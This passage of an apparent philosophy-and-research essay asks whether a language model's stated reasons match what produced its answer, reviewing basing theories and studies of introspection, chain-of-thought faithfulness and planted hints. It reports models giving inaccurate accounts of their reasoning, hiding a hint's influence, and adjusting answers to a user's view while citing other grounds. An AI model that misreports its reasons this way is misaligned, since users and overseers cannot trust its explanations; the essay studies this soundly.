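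Another difficulty is that young children seem to believe things for reasons before they have any concept of evidence, and adults may have reasons they are unaware of. People can also think something is a good reason because of an influence unrelated to its merits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult leader tells him. When the leader says that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, Ezekiel accepts this, but it would be strange if all his beliefs about the weather and his shoe size were now based on his belief in God.

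A model could easily satisfy a simple doxastic theory, at least in what it says. If asked whether a blotched stem is good evidence of hemlock, it will probably say yes. If we take that yes to express a belief about evidence, the blotches become the ground for its assertion, even if only the mention of Socrates led it to say hemlock. Ezekiel's problem could arise here too, because training that rewards confident explanations might lead a model to endorse whatever reason it has just given.

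Keith Korcz tries to rule out Ezekiel by requiring that a person's view of a reason come from the reason and the belief themselves, not from someone else's say-so. A model that met this requirement would endorse the blotched stem as evidence of hemlock but reject the presence of leaves as evidence. Korcz also accepts ordinary causes as a second way for a belief to rest on a reason.

The disagreement about the lawyer matters more to his next client than to the court, which can check the complicated reasoning for itself. A client who hires him because he was right last time is really relying on the cards. A user who wants to rely on the model's next identification is in the same position as the client, so for her purposes a doxastic or counterfactual theory counts too many reasons as the speaker's own grounds.

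### Making a reason one's own by saying so

All these theories assume that a person's ground is settled before anyone asks about it. Adam Leite challenges this assumption in *On Justifying and Being Justified* (2004). He calls it part of the "Spectatorial Conception", the view that the facts that determine whether a belief is justified are already in place when people state their reasons, and that people merely report those facts, like spectators of their own beliefs.

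Giving reasons doesn't feel much like reporting what caused a belief. When someone asks Miss Knowit why she thinks Mansour is guilty, she thinks about Mansour, the weapon and the witnesses, and considers what shows that he did it. She is unlikely to search her memory for how she came to believe it. When she says "His fingerprints were on the weapon", she also commits herself to that claim. If the fingerprints turn out to be someone else's, she has to find another reason or give up the belief.

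On the spectator's picture, if a critic refuted every reason she gave, she could reply that she must have misreported what her belief rests on, that its real basis may well be sound, and that a psychologist would have to find out what it is. Nobody would accept this as a defence of a guilty verdict, because we judge her belief by the reasons she is prepared to stand behind.

Leite therefore holds that a belief is justified if the person can responsibly justify it. Because declaring a reason commits the speaker to it, a sincere declaration can make the reason hers even if it was not before.

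Saying so isn't always enough, though. In later work Leite sets two conditions for holding a belief responsibly:

1. The belief must not come from rationalisation, self-deception or some similar irrationality.
2. The person must hold it in a way that is appropriately sensitive to the relevant parts of what else they think.

People meet the second condition if the dispositions that led them to form the belief were, and still are, responsive to whether they have relevant reasons. They don't need to have reasoned their way to the belief.

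These conditions exclude the rationaliser. A father might believe that his daughter is the best violinist in her orchestra and cite her perfect tuning. When a recording shows that she plays flat, he cites her phrasing, and when a teacher criticises that, he cites her stage presence. He means what he says each time, but none of these reasons explains his belief. He holds it because she is his daughter. Leite accepts that a rationaliser's declared reasons are not really his reasons, however sincere he is.

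This exception restores some of the authority that Leite denied the spectator. If declared reasons have to explain the belief, speakers can be wrong about whether they do, and an observer may know better. Since a declaration cannot change how a belief first arose, Leite's view is most plausible if the reasons need only explain why the speaker holds the belief after declaring them.

Suppose Miss Not cites the fingerprints when she has to defend her verdict to the other jurors. She then takes them seriously, and would now change her mind if the laboratory withdrew them. She has made the fingerprints her reason, but it would still be false for her to say that they convinced her during the trial.

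### Whether the model is a rationaliser

Leite's exception can seem to describe a language model, which gives an answer and then produces suitable reasons for it, wherever the answer came from. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that when a model explains a person's choice with a coherent psychological story, it may be generating a rationale without identifying what led to the choice.

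*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) takes the more relaxed view that when we ask a model why it gave an answer, we want reasons that would make sense of the answer if they were true, not a list of its internal activations. People can't inspect the workings of their brains either, and we don't reject their explanations for that reason.

Users who ask about a plant don't want a list of activations, and they aren't requesting one when they ask whether the model went by the stem or by Socrates. "I went by the stem" is an ordinary explanation in terms of reasons, and it is false if the model's answer depended only on Socrates.

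The model also differs from the father, whose love keeps him believing whatever happens to his reasons. A model that said "hemlock" because of Socrates might have nothing comparable to make it keep its answer. If the user says that she misremembered and the stem was plain green, the model may well withdraw the answer, as someone who relied on the blotches should.

That withdrawal would show little if the model backed down just as readily at any expression of doubt. If its answer now rests on the blotches, the model should reconsider when she retracts her report of them, but keep its answer when she corrects something irrelevant, such as the day she found the plant. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, examined one short answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and concluded that the model could talk about revising its position but "does not cleanly own withdrawals".

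So Leite's view can support what a model goes on to maintain, but not its account of how it reached the answer. If the mention of Socrates produced the answer and the model says that it identified the plant by its stem, the exception applies, and nothing the model does later will make that statement true. But if the blotches produced the answer, the model isn't rationalising, even though it wrote the reason down afterwards. Whether a model is rationalising therefore has to be settled separately for each answer.

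### If there are no beliefs to base

Some philosophers would say that none of this applies to a model, because basing is a relation between beliefs and reasons, and a model has no beliefs. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, argues that the relation must hold between mental states. People can usually retrieve, revise and take responsibility for their reasons, and he thinks they can do this only because the reasons are states of their own minds. He allows that basing might be realised in brain processing, but denies that a belief is properly based if its cause is just ordinary brain processing. By the same reasoning, a map of a model's features presumably isn't enough to establish basing.

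*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument that some models have no beliefs, even if their internal states represent the world. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are good or bad according to how well they help it predict. If a false but simpler picture of the world predicted the text better, that picture would not be defective. Since truth isn't the standard for these states, they aren't beliefs.

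But Hofweber and colleagues don't think this rules out beliefs in every model. When developers train a model further by rewarding truthful answers, its internal states can acquire truth as a standard, and so become beliefs. This seems right, but the same training may also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant, and it isn't clear how important truth has to be among these standards for a state to count as a belief.

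*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) finds the present evidence inconclusive on whether language models have degrees of belief. Researchers can use a model's internal activations to predict better than chance whether statements are true, which makes it plausible that models have attitudes of some kind towards those statements. The paper gives little weight to models' own reports of confidence, because models are trained to mimic how people talk.

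Defining basing without beliefs may avoid the question. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) applies the idea to what a model does, and concludes that language models lack proper basing. In one experiment, a model chose settings to make programs run faster and explained each choice. Its choices improved performance 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. For one program, it predicted a speed-up from fewer cache misses (failures to find data in the processor's fast memory). The program ran slightly faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed flat.

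When the model adjusted the training of a neural network instead, the pattern reversed. Its explanations were right 90% of the time, but its choices helped only 60% of the time. It once recognised that a change had made the training unstable, but its fix left the network performing worse. Chacón Sartori infers that the model's actions don't come from its explanations.

These results show that a model's explanations can be wrong when its actions succeed and right when they fail, but those explanations may still have been its grounds for acting. A nineteenth-century doctor who opened the windows to let out disease-carrying vapours may have helped his patients in ways he knew nothing about, but the vapours were still his reason for opening the windows. A doctor who diagnoses an illness correctly and prescribes the wrong drug is still acting on the diagnosis. To find out whether the model acted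 on its explanation, we would have to change the explanation and see whether it acted differently.

A better restatement can start from *Epistemic Reasons II*, which says that people can treat something as a reason without having the concept of a reason, much as a cat can treat something as prey without having the concept of prey. On its account, a person believes something for a reason if she is disposed to treat considerations of that kind as reasons for beliefs of that kind, and this is why the reason leads her to the belief. If we replace the belief with an answer, we get something like this. A system's answer rests on a consideration if:

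1. the system represents the consideration,
2. it is generally disposed to let considerations of that kind count for or against answers of that kind, and
3. this disposition explains why it gives the answer, or why it stands by it.

The blotches would meet these conditions if the model registered them, generally identified plants by their features, and said "hemlock" for that reason. The mention of Socrates might also help explain the answer, but mentioning a philosopher shouldn't count towards identifying a plant. If it did count, it would be a bad ground, like Bobby's fortune cookie, or perhaps no ground at all, like Jessie's lesion.

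Silva and Oliveira describe a related account, in which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise the belief should the reason fail. We could apply this account to a model's answers, and it would explain why taking back the blotches is a useful test. A thermometer would fail this test because, although it responds to heat, its reading stays the same when someone tells it that it is hanging above a radiator.

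Miracchi Titus and Carter, in *What the Tortoise Should Do*, describe a dilemma that also applies to this restatement. If a theory explains basing as a neutral process, it leaves out that basing a belief on a reason is something the believer does. If it adds a principle linking the reason to the belief, it requires too much thinking from the believer and threatens a regress, since the believer would presumably need a reason to accept the principle too. The restatement describes a process, so it may leave out whatever makes a reason someone's own in the fullest sense. Leite would probably object that it leaves out the speaker's act of taking a stand.

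The user with the plant may not mind, since she mainly wants to know whether the answer depended on the stem.

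## What a model can draw on when asked for its reasons

When the user with the plant asks "why?", the model writes a new reply token by token, as it wrote the first one. It can draw on the conversation so far, the internal states it computes while processing that conversation, a reasoning trace if the system has kept one, and what it learned in training about plants and about explaining. Only some of these could contain information about what led the model to answer "hemlock".

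### From "why?" to a reply

The conversation contains her description of the plant, her remark about Socrates, the word "hemlock" and her question. Either the stem she described or the remark about Socrates could have led the model to say "hemlock", but the transcript would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which one did.

The internal states are more promising. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. When it produces a new token, it can use the activations from earlier tokens, which systems usually store to save time. If the mention of Socrates made the model more likely to write "hemlock", the activations just before that word probably contain some trace of that influence, which the model can use when it later gives its reasons. So the causes of the first answer could influence the model's account of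 them.

The model could recompute its activations from the same text, so it matters little whether the system stores them. It matters more that a different model would compute different ones. But nothing guarantees that the model uses the information in its activations when it explains itself. Some information is also permanently lost. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so if "hemlock" had a probability of 60% and "wild carrot" 30%, chance helped decide which one the user saw, and the only record of that draw is the word itself.

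A reasoning trace could help if the model still has it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual format, in which recent reasoning models put special tags around the trace and write the final answer after them. Whether the trace survives until the next question depends on the system. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, write the conversation before the nth reply as

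Hₙ = U₁ · A₁ · U₂ · A₂ · … · Uₙ₋₁ · Aₙ₋₁ · Uₙ

where each U is a user's message and each A is an answer. The model computes a trace from Hₙ, then computes its reply from Hₙ and the new trace together. Earlier traces don't appear in Hₙ. In a system built this way, whatever the model wrote while settling on "hemlock" has disappeared by the time the user asks why, and any new trace is about her new question.

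In their experiment, they trained five open models to imitate a simple classifier, which multiplies eight numbers by fixed weights and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. On request, a model gave either a bare answer or a worked explanation ending in an answer, producing each without seeing the other. The explanations reached the right answer at least 99% of the time, but the bare answers were right only 47% to 64% of the time, little better than chance. The bare answer matched the explanation's answer in 47% to 63% of cases. When the models first wrote a compact trace and drew both the answer and the explanation from it, agreement rose to at least 96.5%.

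Without the trace, the explanation was a fresh calculation, and a much better one than whatever had produced the answer. When the models had the trace, they often just copied its intermediate results into both the answer and the explanation. Keeping the trace would help the plant user in the same way, provided that it was faithful. As the cosine example showed, a model can write a trace that describes a calculation it never did.

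The model can still draw on what it learned in training, including that purple blotches are a sign of hemlock and that people who identify plants explain themselves by pointing to such signs. This is enough for a fluent reply. If the user pasted the conversation into another company's chatbot, as if that chatbot had written "hemlock", and asked it why, the second chatbot would probably cite the blotches too, perhaps in the same words, although it has no access to what happened inside the first model.

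If a model can describe itself more accurately than a well-informed outsider can, it may have privileged access, which is information about its own workings that someone who only observes its behaviour lacks. This comparison is a better test than whether the model explains itself well, since a good explanation isn't evidence that it used such information.

### Whether a model can predict itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Looking Inward*. They might give a model the words "Near the summits of Mount" and ask for the second character of the response it would write. If it would have continued with "Fuji", the right answer was "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

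At first the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Each model was then trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model was trained on the same examples. On new tasks, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% against 36.6%. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2%, still well below Llama's accuracy about itself.

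The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it on predictions about the new behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may do this by self-simulation, in which a model internally computes what it would say and then picks out the second character. A model can predict what it would say this way without being able to explain why it would say it. Self-simulation could still help the plant user. She could ask whether the model would have said "hemlock" if she hadn't mentioned Socrates, and if the model could simulate that conversation, it would in effect run the deletion test for her.

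The study's closest test of this had discouraging results, though. The researchers trained models to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Both did much better than chance, so Llama's susceptibility was fairly predictable, but Llama had no inside information about it. The models also failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

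Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, question what the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o can show. Models trained on different data may differ in many ways, and each may predict itself better simply because no other model resembles it as closely. They therefore compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

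They measured how strongly a model favoured a grammatical sentence S₁ over a nearly identical ungrammatical one S₂, using the probabilities it assigned to them:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Song and colleagues asked a model which of two sentences was better English. If the model could introspect, its replies should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, but they didn't. The more alike two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model gave no further advantage. The researchers also found no privileged access when they asked about word prediction.

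These models had not been trained to predict their own behavior, and Binder's models could hardly do so before they were trained to. The two studies are therefore compatible if models have to learn to use information about themselves. But an ordinary chatbot answering "why?" may not have had such training.

### Reporting what counted

Knowing how heavily a model weighs different considerations comes closer to knowing its reasons. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary agents. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a flat. The researchers gave each agent random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the agent chose the option with the higher total:

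total = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

Each o is how much of an attribute the option has, and each ω is the agent's weight for that attribute. The models were given 50 choices per agent but never the weights.

The researchers used new choices to work out how heavily the models were actually weighing each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine being Macbeth and report those weights. The correlation between the reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. It was only 0.10 and −0.01 for the original versions of the models, which hadn't learned the preferences, so the trained models weren't just guessing what people usually want in a flat.

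After the researchers further trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. Reports about choices for entirely new agents also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is harder to interpret, because a model choosing cereal for a stranger is presumably relying on what people usually like, which an outsider could also guess.

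Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Learning to choose as Macbeth does may have taught the models to describe his preferences without introspecting. The untrained reports were also rough, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54² ≈ 0.29).

These reports also fall short for the plant user because they describe a general tendency, and she wants to know what made a difference to one particular answer. A model could correctly report that it gives a lot of weight to stems when it identifies plants, and still have answered "hemlock" this time because of Socrates.

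In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to test whether a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can learn to explain it. Interest in this idea has grown, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

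Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, multiple-choice exam questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" added at the end. They then removed the hint and recorded whether and how the model's answer changed. Removing the hint is the same test as deleting Socrates from the plant conversation. A copy of Qwen trained to predict these changes got the whole prediction right 83.4% of the time, while a Llama model with the same training did so 58.1% of the time.

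Without training, Qwen got it right only 8.9% of the time. The researchers had chosen the questions so that removing the hint changed the answer in about half of them, but it predicted a change in only 8.6%. If the plant model is similar, it will tend to deny that Socrates made any difference, whether or not he did.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations for a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of", and trained models to predict the effect on Qwen's output. The copy of Qwen was right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%.

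A third experiment suggests that the advantage comes from having internals similar to those being described, so a close relative can share it. Models had to describe which kinds of text activated particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. A trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, and its older relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but its score rose to 74.1 when the researchers gave it initial help converting the small model's activations into its own format. The result fits what Song and colleagues found about nearly identical models. Self-knowledge therefore looks less special, but a model may still be the best available source on itself, since users don't usually have a close relative of their chatbot to consult.

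### When the model changes while learning to explain itself

Training a model to explain itself also changes it, so its explanations may end up describing how it behaved before the training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model can learn to describe its current behaviour even when it is trained only on explanations of its earlier behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and penalised it for drifting away from that behaviour. It still drifted a little, so on some questions removing a hint would change the original model's answer but not the trained model's, or the reverse. In 79% of these cases, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour.

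The figure was 82% when the model judged moral dilemmas that users described in the first or third person, and 63% when it decided whether to refuse requests from users with different stated roles. Without the penalty for drifting, the model changed more, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the changed one.

The researchers also looked for the cause inside the model by swapping activations between pairs of questions and measuring how each swap affected the answer and the explanation. Swaps that changed one tended to change the other, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can draw on the same internal states as the answer it explains.

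The ability also extended to behaviour the model had never learned to explain. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions about invented things, without explanations, and its predictions of what removing the hint would do were still correct 90.5% of the time.

But the researchers trained each model on a single type of task and always asked about a cue they had already identified. The plant user's "why?" doesn't name a cue, so the model has to pick out the mention of Socrates from everything else she wrote before it can report whether it mattered. She might do better to ask, "Would you have said hemlock if I hadn't mentioned Socrates?"

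### What would count as looking inward

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even an accurate self-report may not be introspection in the strong sense of a model inspecting its own states. They set two conditions:

1. **Privileged access.** The report must depend on the model's internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone.
2. **Second-order computation.** The report must come from representations that are about the model's other representations, such as one that represents an answer as a guess.

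*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a condition similar to the first. According to Singh and colleagues, the paper requires a self-report to be more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with equal or less computation.

The second condition is needed because everything a model does depends on its internal states. A model uses its activations to judge that a film review is positive, but we wouldn't call that introspection. Singh and colleagues compare this with an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, whereas a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too high could be very accurate even if nothing in the system represented its own states. Self-simulation would meet the first condition but not the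 second.

Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and learned from examples to predict labels derived from its own activations. It did well, but the labels mostly matched whether the sentence described something wrong, which anyone can tell by reading it. When Singh and colleagues used labels that matched a pattern in the activations but not the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than it would have by always giving the most common label.

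In another study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, models predicted how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted it, for example by suggesting that the capital of France is Rome. Llama 3-70B chose the right one of three strength categories 54% of the time. A simple classifier was right 55% of the time when given only representations of the words "France" and "Rome", taken before the model had processed them in context, so this level of accuracy did not require access to the model's beliefs.

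The last experiment, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, does meet the first condition. He added a pattern representing a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It sometimes did, and it rarely reported one when he had added nothing. Singh and colleagues couldn't test that Claude model, so they repeated the experiment with open models and added a condition in which they left the activations alone but told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate option, Llama's answers were close to chance and Qwen mostly replied that nothing had happened.

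The models may therefore have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that these experiments haven't shown that models introspect, not that models can't. They think training could probably teach models to tell the two situations apart.

The plant user doesn't need all of this. If the model reliably reported that Socrates had influenced its answer whenever he had, it wouldn't matter to her whether it represented its own states or followed a simple rule. She could also do without privileged access, since a correct diagnosis from an outsider would serve her as well. But if the model has no such access, she has no special reason to ask it. A general sense that something is unusual wouldn't help her, because she needs to know which of two details mattered.

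### Better reports or different behaviour

Most of the accurate reports came from models with special training, so it is worth asking what such training changes. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, apply it to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, instead of to later replies to "why?". In the version of their method that uses cues, they:

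1. add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and record the model's answers with and without it;
2. show a second model the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue, and ask it to predict the answer without the cue;
3. if the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence, until the second model predicts correctly; and
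4. train the original model towards the reasoning that helped and away from the reasoning that misled.

The method tries to make the model's reasoning show when it follows a cue, not to stop it from following cues. On a set of logic questions answered by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the share of cue-driven answers that the second model could detect from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

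In one example, a woman has eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving for the morning. The user asks whether this was morally unacceptable and adds, "I think the answer is no, but what do you think?" Without that sentence, the model would have answered yes. Before the training, the model called the act minor in its reasoning and answered no. Afterwards, it wrote that the act was clearly inconsiderate and that it would answer yes, but that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and it again answered no.

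After the training, the model gave the same answer but explained it more honestly. But because the model writes its reasoning first, the sentence about adjusting to the user is now part of the input from which it computes its answer. The training may have revealed an existing influence, or it may have taught the model to give way to the user in a new, more explicit way. Hase and Potts found that the model's answers alone had not become easier to predict, so the improvement came from the reasoning. That doesn't show whether the model still reaches those answers the way it did before.

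The results were weaker with more varied changes in place of the cues, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. Predictions improved by about 2 points on the logic questions. On two of the four sets of questions, predictions improved because training had made the model's answers more consistent, not because its reasoning had become more informative.

Training the model to disclose what influenced it carried over to new cues that favoured an answer, but hardly to cues that counted against one. For Qwen3-235B, a combined score for catching real influences and avoiding false alarms rose from 34% to 72% on favourable cues, but only from 53% to 57% on unfavourable ones. Training a model to disclose that it followed a professor's opinion might therefore do little to make it disclose other kinds of influence.

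Larger models may learn more from such training. Before training, Qwen3-235B scored 35% on new cues, no better than the far smaller Qwen3-4B. Afterwards, it scored 70% and the smaller model scored 61%. Most models in all these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so current models might do better, particularly if their developers train them for it.

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish two aims of such training: "self-description", which changes a model's reports to fit its behaviour, and "self-alignment", which changes its behaviour to fit its reports. Li and colleagues suggest that changing the behaviour may sometimes be better, because an explanation that misdescribes how a model decides can still describe how it ought to decide.

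If a developer found that the plant model answered "hemlock" because of Socrates but cited the stem, they could remove the mismatch by training the model either to cite Socrates or to base its answer on the stem instead. A test that only compared the model's reports with its behaviour would give both results the same score. Telling them apart would require comparing the trained model with its original behaviour. Li and colleagues had the trained model explain a fixed copy of the original, so the improvement they measured must have come from the explanations.

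Someone about to pick wild plants would be better off with the model that ignores Socrates. But as with Leite's declared reasons, the change could affect only later answers, and the user asked about one the model had already given.

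## How far stated reasons match what moved the answer

The plant conversation doesn't show whether the stem or Socrates led the model to answer "hemlock". To measure how often a model's stated reasons are accurate, researchers need cases where they can independently determine what moved the answer. They also have to decide what they mean by "faithful", which can describe two different relations between an answer and its explanation.

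### Two kinds of faithfulness

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness from causal faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Causal faithfulness also requires that the answer depend on the written explanation.

Suppose the plant model writes "The stem is smooth with purple blotches" and then answers "hemlock". If writing something else about the stem would have changed the answer, the answer depends on the written reasoning. If the model would have answered "hemlock" whatever it wrote, the sentence didn't affect the answer, but it could still accurately describe what did, because the blotches in the user's message may have produced the answer directly.

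An explanation that follows the answer can't be causally faithful, since the answer is already on the screen. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) puts the order into two equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

Y = f(X, U₁)

Z = g(X, Y, U₂)

X is the prompt, Y the answer and Z the explanation. Each U stands for other influences, such as the model's general tendencies and randomness in choosing tokens. The answer can influence the explanation but not the reverse, because Y appears in the second equation but Z doesn't appear in the first. Something in U₁, such as a habit of favouring the first option in a list, might decide the answer without leaving any sign in Z.

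The plant user asks "why?" after the answer, so the reasons the model gives can have only explanatory faithfulness. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer could have both kinds of faithfulness, but sometimes the model has in effect answered before it starts to reason.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such early answers in five small open models. They asked four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a statement about history contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether some behaviour was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the model's activations at the final colon, before the model had written anything.

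At each layer, they averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. For a new question, they measured how closely the model's activations pointed in this direction and used that score to predict its answer. They report success as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

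The AUC was above 0.98 for every model on anachronisms and social behaviour, but ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sport and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logic. Written reasoning also helped most on logic. For example, it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90% on logic, but made almost no difference to its 87% on anachronisms. The models apparently worked out much of the logic as they wrote, but had mostly settled the other answers beforehand.

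To test whether the direction had any influence, Cox and colleagues added or subtracted a multiple of w in the activations at every token the model then wrote. This pushed the model towards "yes" or "no", and often made it abandon a correct answer. Equally strong pushes in random directions changed fewer answers. In one example, a model had correctly answered a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, but when pushed towards "yes" it wrote "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and got the question wrong. In other cases, a model wrote only true statements and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

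The Messi case is ambiguous. The push may have fixed the answer, and the model then invented a premise to suit it. But the researchers were pushing at every token, so the push may instead have produced the false statement about Messi, and the model may have reasoned from that to the wrong answer. In that case, the answer did depend on the written reasoning. The cases with true premises are clearer, because the model changed its answer even though its reasoning didn't support the new one.

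A model's early answer can also change when its written reasoning is altered. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answers changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with mistaken reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. The models could reach those answers without any reasoning, but they still followed bad reasoning when they had it. Whether an answer depends on the written reasoning therefore varies with what replaces that reasoning.

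Reasons that a model gives after reaching an answer can still be accurate. A historian who reads that Napoleon checked his phone sees the mistake at once and only then explains that there were no phones, but that is still how she knew. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives some evidence that reasons can come late without being inaccurate. In its experiments, models with strong initial beliefs mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when those beliefs were weak. Reading an answer from a model's activations shows when the model had it, but not what it was based on.

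### Planted hints

Researchers can be surer of what influenced an answer if they introduce the cause themselves. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added features to the prompt that favoured a particular answer, such as an authority's opinion or a pattern in the positions of the answers to earlier examples. These features changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

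In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues then used six kinds of hint to test newer models trained to reason at length. According to Young, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39%.

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints towards a randomly chosen wrong option. One hint attributed the option to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and a third to an answer key that someone had accessed without permission. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option. The least susceptible model switched in 20.2% of trials and the most susceptible in 44.6%.

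Hints were known to have influenced 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning for 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it only weakly.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the main figures, Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint or merely mentioned it. A second method, which searched for keywords and consulted judges only if it found none, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3% respectively. A model could write "the professor says C, but let me check" and then argue for C as if it had reached C independently. The search would count that as an acknowledgement, although the reasoning would mislead a reader about what decided the answer.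 Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found, perhaps because of a looser criterion, more explicit hints or changes to the model.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but the claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

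Young compares the reasoning traces with the final replies. Words connected with the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but the prompt only asked them to select an answer, so a short reply may have left out the hint along with every other reason. The gap still matters to someone who later asks the model why it gave its answer, because the system may have discarded the trace, where the model was most likely to mention the hint.

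### Asking why after a planted hint

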